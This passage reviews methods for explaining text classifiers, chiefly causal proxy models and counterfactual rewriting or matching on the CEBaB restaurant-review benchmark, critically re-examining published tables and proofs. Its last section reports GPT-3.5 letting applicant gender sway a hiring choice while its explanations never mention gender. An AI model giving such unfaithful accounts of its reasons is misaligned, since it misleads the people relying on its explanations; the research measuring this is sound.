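The label loss makes little difference. The gain of 0.02 in L2 is within the variation between BERT's three training runs, but it is probably real because the same gain appears for all four target models.

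Without the swap loss, the proxy is almost useless for explanation. Its L2 distance of 0.79 is about what a method would get by predicting no change, and its cosine distance of 0.60 is worse than the 0.53 of a randomly chosen review. This variant was still trained to make each concept's label predictable from its slice, but that training did not make the later layers use the concept from that slice. Elazar and colleagues had similarly found in BERT that a probe can detect information whose deletion hardly affects the output.

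The last row of the table gives the results of swapping the same slices in the target itself. The L2 distance and the norm difference are both close to 0.8, which suggests that the swaps barely change the target's output. BERT does not keep its information about food in those 192 numbers before proxy training. Finding that information in the proxy's food slice therefore does not show where the target stores it.

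The drop in F1 without the swap loss is odd, because the imitation loss should keep the proxy's ratings close to the target's. For RoBERTa, the drop is even larger, from 0.71 to 0.39. The cosine-based stopping rule, which Wu and colleagues also use for the input-token proxy, may be responsible. Since even a useless classifier can score well on cosine distance, this rule could select a version of the proxy that has become worse at rating reviews. The rule has another drawback even for the full BERT proxy, whose L2 distance and norm difference were still falling when its cosine distance reached a low point.

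### Choosing the layer, the width and the source text

The error depends heavily on which layer contains the slices. Wu and colleagues tried every second layer from 2 to 12 and generally found lower errors in deeper layers. For BERT and RoBERTa, however, the last layer was slightly worse than the best earlier one. The researchers suggest that the network benefits from having some layers left to process the swapped information. GPT-2 doesn't fit this explanation, since its best results came from the last layer.

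Other applications of interchange intervention training are also sensitive to location. In the pointer experiment, Geiger and colleagues found that units closer to the output did not work. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025), which uses the method to predict blood sugar in people with type 1 diabetes, warns that different ways of assigning variables to units can give different results. Libraries for intervening on neural networks, such as *pyvene* (2024), make it easy to set up the training at a chosen layer, but the researcher still has to choose the layer.

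Wider slices also gave lower errors for the three transformers, though the gains shrank at each step from 1 to 16, 64, 128 and 192 numbers. A concept with three values could in principle fit into a single number, but wide slices may work better because they replace more of the old state. With one number per concept, 764 of the start token's 768 numbers stay unchanged, and the proxy has to learn to ignore any traces of the old food value in them. The LSTM did best with 64 numbers per concept, slightly below the maximum of 75.

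Wu and colleagues picked the best of these settings by their test-set scores and used them for their other results. The hidden-state proxy's reported errors may therefore be somewhat lower than they would be on new reviews.

They also varied the source text used to explain a review. The table gives BERT's L2 distance for proxies trained on human edits and on sampled pairs.

| Source text | Human edits | Sampled pairs |
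|---|---|---|
| Has the requested value according to its human label | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Has the requested value according to the label classifier | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Chosen at random | 0.70 | 0.74 |

A random source often has the wrong value for the concept, so the swap may insert good food when the request was for bad food. The large increase in error confirms that the content of the slice affects the proxy's output. If the proxy ignored its slices, or responded the same way to any swap, the choice of source would not affect the error.

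In the second row, the small classifier from the auxiliary loss chooses the source. This works about as well as choosing with human labels, so an analyst can take sources from an unlabelled collection of reviews. This is a practical reason to keep the label loss even though it barely lowers the effect error.

### Tracing words through one concept's slice

An analyst may also want to know which words in a review affect the rating by way of a particular concept. Wu and colleagues adapt Integrated Gradients, a method that assigns each part of an input a share of the output. It starts from a blank text $x'$ made up of padding tokens and moves in small steps towards the real text $x$. At each step, it measures how strongly the output responds to each input number $x_j$, then averages the responses and multiplies by the total change in that number:

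$$\text{IG}_j(x) = (x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial P\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_j}\, d\alpha$$

A word's score is the sum of the results for all the numbers that represent the word. A positive score means the word pushes the rating towards the positive classes.

The adapted version counts only the influence that passes through one concept's slice. By the chain rule, this is the slice's response to the input number multiplied by the output's response to the slice:

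$$\frac{\partial P}{\partial H^{C}} \cdot \frac{\partial H^{C}}{\partial x_j}$$

For the word "delicious" and the food slice, the result estimates how much the word raises the rating through what the proxy stores about the food. It leaves out influence that reaches the last two layers through other tokens' states, so the scores for the four concepts may not account for the whole output.

The published evidence is one example sentence, in which the writer complains about loud music and tasteless decorations but praises the friendly waiters and delicious pasta. All the models rate it as neutral. A good set of slices should give negative scores for noise and ambiance and positive ones for service and food. The table gives each concept's overall score in the target, the proxies trained without the swap loss or without the label loss, and the full proxy.

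| Concept | Expected sign | Target | Without swap loss | Without label loss | Full proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | − | +0.04 | +0.31 | −0.98 | −1.34 |
| Ambiance | − | +0.03 | +0.25 | −0.24 | −0.61 |
| Service | + | +0.26 | +0.16 | +1.16 | +1.75 |
| Food | + | +0.11 | +0.23 | +1.11 | −0.88 |

The target's scores are all slightly positive, as expected if its state is not divided by concept. The proxy without the swap loss doesn't separate complaints from praise either. The proxy without the label loss has the right sign for all four concepts. In its noise slice, "loud" has the most negative score, and in its service slice, "friendly" and "waiter" contribute most to the positive score. But "delicious" also gets a positive score in the service slice, even though it describes the pasta. Wu and colleagues point out this mistake and suggest that such attributions could help developers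 find faults in a model.

The full proxy gives food a score of −0.88, although the sentence praises the food. The food score was positive after each of the first six passes through the training data, peaking at +1.54 after the second and falling to +0.62 after the sixth. Over those passes, the service score rose from +0.05 to +2.14. The proxy may have gradually moved some of the praise for the pasta into the service slice, but one sentence is not enough to establish this. The negative score could also come from the attribution method itself, because it follows a path of artificial half-blank texts.

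The full proxy and the one without the label loss have almost the same effect error, at 0.45 and 0.47, but on this sentence the food slice raises the rating in one and lowers it in the other. A low average error after swaps therefore doesn't guarantee that the attributions for an individual review make sense. To find out how often they do, researchers could collect many reviews in which people have marked the words about each concept, and check how much of each slice's score falls on those words.

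### Removing the food from the rating

The swap can also make a classifier depend less on a concept, for example if a booking site wants ratings that disregard the food. Wu and colleagues tested this with a hidden-state proxy for BERT. For each test review, they replaced the food slice with one from a source text that doesn't mention food. The correlation between the proxy's predicted ratings and the reviews' food labels fell by 57.5 percent. The correlations for other concepts also changed, and the researchers leave reducing these side effects to future work.

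Both results are hard to interpret because service is a confounder. Even a perfect removal would leave some correlation with food, so the 57.5 percent figure doesn't measure how much of the proxy's real dependence on food is gone.

The changes in the other correlations are ambiguous for the same reason. They could come from service information in the food slice, but some change would occur even if the slice contained only information about food. Some of the original correlation between service and the rating came from the food, and would disappear along with the food's influence. Service would also account for a larger share of the remaining differences between ratings, which would strengthen its correlation.

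Edited reviews allow a more direct test. If a crowdworker deletes only the opinion on the food, the target's rating of the shortened review is the rating the proxy should output after the swap. An analyst could compare the two ratings for each review without having to separate the effect of the food from that of the service.

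## How accurate the proxies are and whether they can replace the model

With human edits as training pairs, both kinds of proxy predicted the effects of concept changes on BERT with an L2 distance of 0.45. The best earlier method reached 0.74, and predicting no change would give about 0.8. Wu and colleagues published these results in 2022 for four target models: BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and an LSTM, all small by today's standards. In the abstract of the 2023 conference version, they go further and conclude that the best proxy "can simply replace" its target because it rates reviews about as well.

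### Effect errors for four classifiers

The table gives all three distances for BERT and the L2 distance for the other targets. Lower distances are better. In the GPT-3 rows, a language model rewrites the review and the target model rates the rewritten review.

| Method | BERT, L2 | BERT, cosine | BERT, norm difference | RoBERTa, L2 | GPT-2, L2 | LSTM, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier result | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
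| Random review | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| **Sampled pairs** | | | | | | |
| GPT-3 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| Input-token proxy | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Hidden-state proxy | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| **Human edits** | | | | | | |
| GPT-3 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Input-token proxy | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.52 |
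| Hidden-state proxy | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.54 |

The top row combines the best results from several earlier methods. For BERT, the L2 distance comes from the S-Learner, the cosine distance from nullspace projection and the norm difference from the label-matched review. Wu and colleagues write that both proxies beat these pooled results "in every evaluation setting by a large margin". This is true of the proxies trained on human edits, but with sampled pairs, the hidden-state proxy for RoBERTa only ties with the best earlier norm difference, at 0.45.

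For BERT, predicting no change gives an L2 error of 0.8. Proxies trained on sampled pairs reduce this error by a fifth to a quarter, and those trained on human edits reduce it by a little under half. A typical prediction is therefore still off by more than half the length of a typical effect.

The two kinds of proxy are about equally accurate. With human edits, the input-token proxy matches or beats the hidden-state proxy on every target and every distance, by at most 0.04. The hidden-state proxy's results also have standard deviations of up to 0.05 between training runs.

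The cosine results look less impressive next to methods that ignore the request. For BERT, the proxies trained on sampled pairs have cosine distances of 0.45 and 0.46, against 0.53 for a random review and 0.52 for an untrained network. Their lead over the untrained network is about half their lead over the best earlier method. For RoBERTa, the lead over the untrained network is even smaller, at 0.46 and 0.47 against 0.51. Training on human edits gives a much clearer improvement, with distances between 0.35 and 0.39 for these two models.

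### How much of the gain comes from the training pairs

The comparison with earlier methods is uneven because those methods had no edited reviews to learn from. Adding edited reviews barely helped the S-Learner and lowered the L2 distance of the label-matched review method for BERT only from 0.81 to 0.79. But neither method learns from the difference between the two texts in a pair, and CausaLM and nullspace projection never received the edits.

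GPT-3 is the only baseline that uses each original text together with its edited version. For each review, Wu and colleagues wrote a prompt with six human-edited examples of the requested change, whose original texts had the same overall sentiment and the same starting value for the concept as the review. GPT-3 then edited the review, and the target model rated the result. In one case, GPT-3 was asked to make the service positive. It changed an "unresponsive and misinformed" server to an "attentive and responsive" one and left the sentences about the food and the romantic ambiance unchanged.

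With these examples, GPT-3 ties with both proxies in L2 distance on BERT, comes within 0.02 of the better proxy on RoBERTa and GPT-2, and beats both on the LSTM. This may be because the LSTM's proxies are also LSTMs, which are weak networks for predicting the effects of an edit, while the quality of GPT-3's rewriting doesn't depend on the model being explained.

Much of the improvement seems to come from having good examples of each concept change, and a proxy is only one way to use them. A simpler baseline would help separate the effect of the examples from that of the proxy. It could learn to predict the target's five scores for the edited review from the requested change and the five scores for the original, without access to the text. If the proxy still did better than this baseline, the difference would have to come from its use of the text.

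GPT-3 does much worse with sampled pairs. Its prompts then contain four examples in which the "edited" text is really another diner's review, so they do little to show that the original wording should be preserved. For GPT-2 and the LSTM, GPT-3's L2 distance is worse than the S-Learner's. Wu and colleagues conclude that their proxies handle poor training pairs better. The L2 and cosine distances support this, but GPT-3 still beats both proxies on the norm difference for BERT and RoBERTa.

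The comparison with the earlier methods is fairest when the proxies are trained on sampled pairs, since these come from the same 1,755 labelled reviews. With these pairs, the proxies lower the L2 distance for BERT from 0.74 to 0.63 and 0.60. The proxies still have one advantage, because the rule for stopping training apparently relied on human edits even in this case. In the project notes copied by Ecosyste.ms, switching to sampled pairs changes only the setting for the training texts, and the listed commands have no separate setting for the development pairs.

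The advantage is probably small, because the human edits determine only the stopping point, out of roughly 350 candidates for the input-token proxy. That could hardly explain a fall in L2 distance from 0.74 to 0.63, though it could explain some of the much narrower lead in cosine distance over an untrained network.

### A second group's test with some concepts hidden

Four of the five people who developed the proxies also helped to create the benchmark, so a test by other researchers is valuable. In *MCCE*, Gao and Chen (2024) trained their own input-token proxies on the human edits, for BERT, RoBERTa and the much larger Llama 3. Their test differs from the original because they always left out one or two of the four concepts, to study what happens when an analyst's list is incomplete. The loss they describe also omits the imitation part and keeps only the counterfactual part.

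Their own method, MCCE, extends the S-Learner. It fits a linear model to the target's output, using the known concept labels together with "pseudo-concepts", numbers computed from a network's hidden state. To keep the pseudo-concepts from duplicating the labels, Gao and Chen remove everything that a linear function of the labels could predict:

$$C_{\text{pseudo}} = (I - \Pi)H, \qquad \Pi = C(C^{\top}C)^{-1}C^{\top}$$

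Here $C$ contains the known labels of all the reviews, $H$ contains their hidden states, and $\Pi H$ is the part of $H$ that the labels predict. The remainder can include information about the missing concepts. MCCE needs no edited reviews for training.

The table gives average errors over all ways of hiding two concepts.

| Target | Distance | Label-matched review | S-Learner | Input-token proxy | MCCE |
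|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | L2 | 1.52 | 1.29 | 1.01 | 1.02 |
| BERT | Cosine | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| RoBERTa | L2 | 1.48 | 1.30 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| RoBERTa | Cosine | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3 | L2 | 1.32 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3 | Cosine | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

Gao and Chen's L2 distances are about twice those of Wu and colleagues, but they must be on a different scale. For the label-matched review, $N(x)$ cancels, so the L2 distance is the distance between two rows of scores. If both rows were probabilities, this distance could not exceed $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. The averages are 1.52 and 1.48, so Gao and Chen probably used raw logits.

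Ratios within each study are a safer guide. In this test, the proxy's L2 distance for BERT is about 66 percent of the label-matched review's, or 64 percent with only one concept hidden. In the original experiment with all four concepts, it was 57 percent. The proxy also beats the S-Learner in every comparison but one, which is a tie. The basic finding holds when other researchers test it on a newer model, although the proxy's lead is somewhat smaller.

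The close result for MCCE is more awkward for the proxy. MCCE estimates an effect by subtracting the target's real output from the linear model's output $G$ with the new label. If the pseudo-concepts stay as they are, the estimate splits into two parts:

$$G(c', x) - N(x) = \beta\,(c' - c) + \bigl[G(c, x) - N(x)\bigr]$$

The linear method predicts a fixed effect, which is the same for every review that undergoes the same change, plus the linear model's error on the unedited review. It does about as well as a neural network that reads the whole review and has trained on edited pairs. Measuring effects on logits may have helped it, because a concept's effect on logits can be nearly constant even when its effect on probabilities varies a lot. Running MCCE with all four concepts and with probabilities would make its results directly comparable with the original ones.

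### Rating reviews in the target's place

A proxy that explains well might still be a poor classifier. The table gives macro-F1 (higher is better), a version of F1 that counts rare star ratings as much as common ones.

| | Target | Input-token, sampled pairs | Hidden-state, sampled pairs | Input-token, human edits | Hidden-state, human edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
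| RoBERTa | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| GPT-2 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| LSTM | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.59 |

For BERT and RoBERTa, the proxies trained on human edits score within 0.01 of their targets. The LSTM's input-token proxy scores 0.54, compared with 0.60 for the LSTM itself. GPT-2's hidden-state proxy scores 0.68, compared with 0.65 for GPT-2. The higher score is useful to someone who wants accurate ratings, but it also means that the proxy and GPT-2 disagree on some reviews, because a perfect copy would have the same score.

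Very different models can reach similar scores on this task. Gao and Chen also trained their linear model to predict readers' ratings directly. When one concept was hidden and the input was BERT's hidden states, it matched their BERT classifier's macro-F1 of 0.72.

### Explaining its own ratings

Once a proxy replaces the target, it has to explain its own ratings instead of the target's. Wu and colleagues tested this by putting $P$ in place of $N$ throughout the effect error. For the input-token proxy, the true effect is then $P(\tilde x) - P(x)$ and the predicted effect is $P(x;\, t_{C \leftarrow c'}) - P(x)$, so the difference is

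$$e - \hat e = P(\tilde x) - P(x;\, t_{C \leftarrow c'})$$

When the proxy explains itself, the target model is no longer part of the comparison. The L2 distance then measures how far the proxy's scores for the edited review are from its scores for the original review with a token added. The hidden-state proxy uses a swap instead of a token. Each cell below shows the L2 distance when the proxy explains the target model, followed by an arrow and the distance when it explains itself.

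| | Input-token, sampled pairs | Hidden-state, sampled pairs | Input-token, human edits | Hidden-state, human edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.63 → 0.63 | 0.60 → 0.52 | 0.45 → 0.42 | 0.45 → 0.38 |
| RoBERTa | 0.66 → 0.66 | 0.67 → 0.63 | 0.46 → 0.40 | 0.47 → 0.37 |
| GPT-2 | 0.55 → 0.55 | 0.51 → 0.41 | 0.41 → 0.38 | 0.41 → 0.36 |
| LSTM | 0.66 → 0.66 | 0.64 → 0.41 | 0.52 → 0.46 | 0.54 → 0.42 |

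Most proxies explain themselves better than they explain their targets, plausibly because the same weights process both the edited review and the original review with its token. If a proxy scores a review too highly when it calls the lobster terrible, it probably does so in both cases. Those errors cancel when the proxy explains itself, but not when it explains the target.

Wu and colleagues state that both kinds of proxy improve in this way. But the input-token proxy trained on sampled pairs doesn't improve for any of the four targets. Its 12 averages, one for each target and distance, and their standard deviations are the same as before. Perhaps this proxy's output on plain reviews stayed almost identical to the target's, which would fit its unchanged macro-F1 scores. In that case it would be the most faithful stand-in, although its explanations are among the least accurate. Such an exact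 match is still surprising after training that adjusts all the weights, so a mix-up in the evaluation is also possible.

A lower L2 distance can also mean that the proxy responds less strongly to everything. If a network gave every text the same scores, using it to explain its own behavior would give an L2 distance of zero. Milder flattening that left the most likely ratings unchanged would not affect macro-F1. In the invented lobster example, flattening the scores at a temperature of 2 leaves four stars the most likely rating before the edit and two stars after it, but shrinks the length of the effect from 0.571 to about 0.33. Errors would tend to shrink with it.

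Cosine distance is less sensitive to such flattening. It also falls for the hidden-state proxies trained on human edits, from 0.36 to 0.30 for BERT and from 0.39 to 0.29 for RoBERTa, so some of their improvement is probably real. For the LSTM's input-token proxy, it rises from 0.45 to 0.50. Interpreting the L2 results properly would require knowing the average length of each proxy's own effects.

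### What a replacement would still have to show

Macro-F1 compares each model's predictions with the readers' ratings, so two models can score equally well while making different mistakes. Two classifiers that each get 70 percent of reviews right could agree on as few as 40 percent of them. An imitation loss makes so little agreement very unlikely, but a developer replacing one model with the other would want to know how often they agree and which reviews would get a different rating.

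*CAuSE* (Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2025) measured this kind of agreement for a related method, which explains frozen classifiers that take an image and text together, such as hateful-meme detectors. A small GPT-2 model receives the classifier's hidden state and writes a short explanation. A copy of the classifier's final layers then predicts the class from GPT-2's output. Training makes this copy match the original on ordinary inputs and after interchange interventions on a random 20 percent of the hidden units in both.

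How closely the explainer's answers match the classifier's depends heavily on the task and the classifier. On hateful memes, the F1 score between the two was above 99 percent for three classifiers but only 71 percent for a fourth, built on the newer model Qwen-VL. For questions about pictures, with 3,129 possible answers, the score ranged from 61 to 88 percent.

The explainer's agreement with the classifier on ordinary inputs also failed to carry over when Bandyopadhyay and colleagues altered the classifier's hidden states to change its answer. For the classifier VisualBERT, agreement on memes dropped from 99 to 48 percent, and the explainer gave a usable answer in only 56 percent of cases. Such artificial states are a harsh test, but they illustrate that high agreement on familiar inputs guarantees little about other cases.

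The restaurant proxies have been tested only on reviews similar to their training data. Both sets come from the same booking site, with edits by crowdworkers following the same instructions. A classifier in use might also receive reviews of takeaway meals or reviews in a mixture of languages. The proxy may well diverge from the target on such reviews, since the imitation loss compares them only on the training texts.

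This would be easy to check, because the target's outputs serve as the reference answers. A developer could run both models on 100,000 unlabelled reviews from another site and count how often their ratings differ. The comparison should cover the probabilities as well as the most probable rating. If a site sends a review to its complaints team whenever one star has a probability above 0.8, it would forward fewer reviews using a proxy with flatter probabilities, even if the proxy agreed with the target on every rating. Checking the explanations on new kinds of text is harder, because that requires new edited pairs.

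### Few later uses

Little follow-up work on causal proxy models appears to have been published. Gao and Chen's experiment is the clearest independent test, and it uses the same restaurant reviews, which they describe as the only public dataset they know of with the labelled counterfactual texts that such a test needs. In 2025, Ecosyste.ms listed the original code with 11 stars, one copy by another developer, and no new code since September 2022. These are crude measures of use, but they suggest that few people have built on the code.

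The method by Bandyopadhyay and colleagues is related to the hidden-state proxy. It swaps randomly chosen units that have no assigned meaning, so it needs no edited texts but offers no way to test what would happen if, for example, the service were bad. Its explanations are sentences modelled on explanations that people or GPT-4o wrote. When a classifier classified a photograph as showing a storm, the explanation was "yes because it is black and white". Bandyopadhyay and colleagues take this as a sign that the classifier may rely on a shortcut. Running the classifier on a colour version would test that directly.

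*On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) presents causal proxy models as a possible way to build interpretable models in medical statistics. It describes them as simpler and inherently interpretable, but the proxies that Wu and colleagues built have the same architecture as the models they explain and nearly the same number of weights.

The need for edited pairs may have limited the method, and language models have since made it much easier to write a counterfactual text when an explanation is needed. A year later, Gat and colleagues used language models this way on the same benchmark, without its edited training reviews.

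## Explaining a model with generated or matched texts

An analyst who has a good stand-in for the missing review does not need a proxy. The target model can rate both texts, and the difference between its outputs estimates the individual concept effect:

$$\hat e = N(\tilde x) - N(x)$$

Here $\tilde x$ is the stand-in, such as a version of the lobster review with a friendly waiter. The stand-in does not depend on the classifier being explained, so the same text can be used for any number of classifiers, whereas each classifier would need its own proxy. Gat and colleagues, who raised that objection to proxies, tested two ways of getting a stand-in. One uses a language model to rewrite the review, and the other searches for the most similar existing review with the requested concept value.

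### Rewriting one concept with a language model

The prompt specifies which concept to change and which concepts to hold fixed. Gat and colleagues derive the fixed concepts from the causal graph. To change the service, for example, the language model must hold food, ambiance and noise fixed, because all four stem from the diner's experience.

Mediators, such as the sore throat that a cough can cause in the medical example from the first section, are harder to handle. To measure the cough's direct effect, the researchers asked GPT-4 to make the cough milder in a patient's letter and leave the other symptoms unchanged. For the total effect, they told GPT-4 that a cough could also affect the throat. One of the two resulting letters described a milder sore throat, and the other left it much the same. The average effect is correct only if the throat improves as often in the generated letters as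 in real patients, and the prompt doesn't give that frequency. The researchers suggest weighting the generated texts to correct for this.

For restaurant reviews, they compared three rewriting methods. Two used ChatGPT, one with only the instruction and the other with the instruction plus three human-edited examples per concept, twelve in all. The third used T5, a much smaller language model that they trained on CEBaB's pairs of original and edited reviews.

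### Finding the closest existing review

For their simple baseline, Abraham and colleagues pick the label-matched review at random from all reviews with the right four labels. Gat and colleagues instead train a network, $\phi$, that turns each text into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. Among candidates that already have the requested value of the concept, the best match is the one whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity $s$ to that of the original review.

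Training uses four sets of texts for each review. The examples below are for the lobster review when the service should become good.

| Set | Example | How it relates to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactuals | Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter. | ChatGPT changed only the service |
| Matches | A cozy atmosphere with great pizza and service. | Another diner's review with the right labels |
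| Wrong edits | Excellent lobster and rude waiter. | ChatGPT changed a different concept |
| Wrong matches | Too expensive for a loud chaos with bland food. | Another diner's review with other labels |

A contrastive loss pulls the review's embedding towards one set, $X_+$, and pushes it away from another, $X_-$:

$$L = -\log \frac{\sum_{x_+} e^{s(x,\,x_+)/\tau}}{\sum_{x_+} e^{s(x,\,x_+)/\tau} + \sum_{x_-} e^{s(x,\,x_-)/\tau}}$$

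The constant $\tau$ is 0.1, so small differences in similarity noticeably change the loss. Suppose the review has a similarity of 0.9 to a counterfactual and 0.8 to a wrong edit. The fraction is then 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If training lowers the second similarity to 0.6, the loss falls to 0.05.

The full loss sums six such terms, one for each pair of sets, so the network learns to rank the sets in the order of the table. Wrong edits rank above wrong matches because they keep the original's style and wording. They are also the easiest to choose by mistake, since "Excellent lobster and rude waiter" looks more like the original than any review by another writer does. When the researchers added such edits to the candidates, leaving the set of wrong edits out of training raised the average L2 distance from 0.70 to 0.83.

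With ordinary candidates, however, leaving out any of the sets made almost no difference. The pool contained only original reviews, so the network had no edits to find or avoid. Training without generated texts gave an L2 distance of 0.66, against 0.65 for the full method. An analyst without access to a language model could therefore still train a useful matcher.

### Errors and running times

Gat and colleagues explained five models that rate reviews: BERT, DistilBERT (a smaller relative of BERT), RoBERTa, and two versions of the language model Llama 2. The table gives the effect error, averaged over the five models and three distances, with one stand-in per explanation and with ten. The last column gives the time for 100 explanations with one stand-in each.

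| Source of the stand-in | One text | Ten texts | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 trained on human edits | 0.28 | 0.24 | 84 |
| ChatGPT with examples | 0.30 | 0.28 | 252 |
| ChatGPT without examples | 0.32 | 0.29 | 245 |
| Learned matcher | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| Label-matched review | 0.58 | 0.49 | 1.95 |
| Random candidate | 0.66 | 0.54 | – |

Generated texts are far more accurate than matched ones, but matching is hundreds of times faster, which matters for large collections. Four concepts with two alternative values each give eight possible changes per review, so explaining 100,000 reviews takes 800,000 stand-ins. At the measured speeds, T5 would need almost eight days and the learned matcher about 36 minutes, though the T5 texts could be reused for every other classifier.

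The learned matcher's weakness is its pool of candidates. When the researchers added the human edits from the test set to the pool, the matcher's error fell to 0.09. It can evidently select a good counterfactual when one is available, but ordinary collections of reviews rarely contain one.

Averaging over $K$ stand-ins helps every method:

$$\hat e = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} N(\tilde x_i) - N(x)$$

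If the stand-ins' errors are independent, averaging $K$ of them divides the variance by $K$. Averaging helps the random candidates most, and ten of them do nearly as well as one review from the learned matcher. This supports averaging, but it is also a reason for caution about the measure, because the mean of ten unrelated outputs is a safe guess, close to the target's typical output, that contains little information about the particular review. For DistilBERT, the learned matcher's L2 error was lowest with about 20 matches, and with 100 it had returned to its level with one.

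The results for BERT can be compared with those of the proxies, but only roughly, because the two sets of experiments trained separate BERT models and averaged errors differently. The label-matched review is a common reference point, since its three errors each differ by at most 0.02 between the two sets.

| Method for BERT | L2 | Cosine | Norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input-token proxy, human edits | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
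| T5 trained on human edits, one text | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| ChatGPT without examples, one text | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Input-token proxy, sampled pairs | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Learned matcher, ten texts | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.41 |

The human edits seem at least as useful for training one rewriter that works for every target model as for training a proxy that works for only one. ChatGPT comes close to the proxy's accuracy without any edited examples, and GPT-3 had already matched it with six examples per prompt. When only unedited reviews are available, matching and the proxy are about equally accurate. The proxy's one remaining advantage is that it needs no language model when it explains a review, while its errors are close to those of generated texts.

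Gat and colleagues built a second benchmark from tweets about topics such as abortion and climate change, in which GPT-4 varied the apparent age, gender and job of the writer. Using texts rewritten by ChatGPT gave an average error of 0.39, compared with 0.59 for the learned matcher and 0.66 for random candidates. This comparison may favor ChatGPT, because GPT-4 wrote the reference texts and two language models from the same company may edit in similar ways. On *LIBERTy*, a later benchmark, matching does better than generation.

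### Ranking concepts in the right order

Analysts often want to know which of two concepts affects a model more, for example whether a hiring model responds more to gender than to experience. Gat and colleagues turn this into a minimum requirement, order-faithfulness. Let $S$ be the score that an explanation method gives to a concept change, averaged over a dataset. The method is order-faithful if, for two changes $C_1$ and $C_2$,

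$$\mathbb{E}[S(C_1)] > \mathbb{E}[S(C_2)] \iff \text{CaCE}_N(C_1) > \text{CaCE}_N(C_2)$$

where CaCE is the average concept effect and the model's output is a single number. The scores need not equal the effects, so a method that added two stars to every estimate would still pass. The effects also keep their signs. A fall of 1.5 stars therefore ranks below a rise of 0.5, although it is the larger effect.

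They prove that explanations based on approximate counterfactuals are always order-faithful, and that any method that ignores causal structure fails for some model after a small change to the process that produces the texts.

The proof of the first half begins by defining an approximate counterfactual as a text whose output differs from the true one only by an error that averages zero:

$$N(\tilde x) = N(x^{C \leftarrow c'}) + \varepsilon, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\varepsilon] = 0$$

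If the model's predictions on generated or matched texts are the same, on average, as they would be under real interventions, then the errors cancel out over many texts and the estimate equals the average concept effect. The ranking based on these estimates is then also right. This reasoning is correct, but an analyst most needs to establish that the predictions do match on average, which it assumes.

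Suppose that bad food lowers a target classifier's rating by 1.0 star on average and bad service lowers it by 0.9. If a language model asked for bad service also tends to make the review's last sentence more negative, lowering the rating by another 0.2 stars, the estimates become 1.0 for food and 1.1 for service. Service now wrongly appears to have the larger effect, and generating more texts only makes that result look more certain. The low errors on CEBaB are evidence that generated texts affect a classifier much as human edits do. They support the assumption that only the requested concept changes, but only as far as that assumption holds for the human edits.

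For the second half, Gat and colleagues define a non-causal method as any calculation from the texts, the model's outputs and the values of the one concept under study. They then construct two models that such a method cannot tell apart. In restaurant terms, suppose that improving the food raises the ratings of model $N$ by $d$ more than improving the service does. Now add a hidden cause, the price level, so that bad food occurs in all cheap restaurants and nowhere else. A second model is

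$$N'(x) = N(x) + 2d \cdot [\text{food is bad}] - 2d \cdot [\text{restaurant is cheap}]$$

where each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. In every real review the two extra terms cancel, so $N'$ and $N$ give identical outputs, and a non-causal method gives them identical explanations. But an intervention that makes the food good in a cheap restaurant removes only the first term. The effect of food on $N'$ is therefore $2d$ smaller than on $N$, which puts it below the effect of service. An explanation that ranks the concepts correctly for one model must be wrong for the other. (The published proof gives the two extra terms the opposite signs, which would enlarge the effect of food. Exchanging the signs repairs it.)

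Matching also fails in the same construction. Every existing review with good food comes from an expensive restaurant, so matching a review of a cheap restaurant to one with good food changes the price as well as the food. The matching error averages $2d$ instead of zero. A rewriter that changed only the food and kept the signs of a cheap restaurant would avoid this. The theorem's guarantee therefore covers matched texts only if there is no unlisted confounder, and the theorem provides no way to check this.

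### Checking a language model's stated reasons

Large language models can explain their own answers in plain sentences when asked, and concept effects offer a way to check those explanations. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two applicants for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. GPT-3.5 preferred the woman in 74 percent of 100 trials, and its explanations cited age, skills and character. When the researchers swapped only the genders, it preferred the 54-year-old, now the woman, in 70 percent, but none of the explanations mentioned gender.

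To make such checks systematic, Matton and colleagues had GPT-4o list the concepts in a question and rewrite the question with one concept changed or removed. They collected 50 answers to each version. A concept's effect is the distance between the two distributions of answers $Y$, averaged over the alternative values $c'$:

$$\text{effect}(x, C) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{c'} D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(P(Y \mid x^{C \leftarrow c'}) \,\|\, P(Y \mid x)\bigr)$$

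Here $m$ is the number of alternative values, and $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the distributions are the same. The second quantity is how often the explanations present the concept as a reason. The faithfulness score for a question is the correlation between the two quantities across that question's concepts. Because most questions contain only a few concepts, a statistical model pools information across questions.

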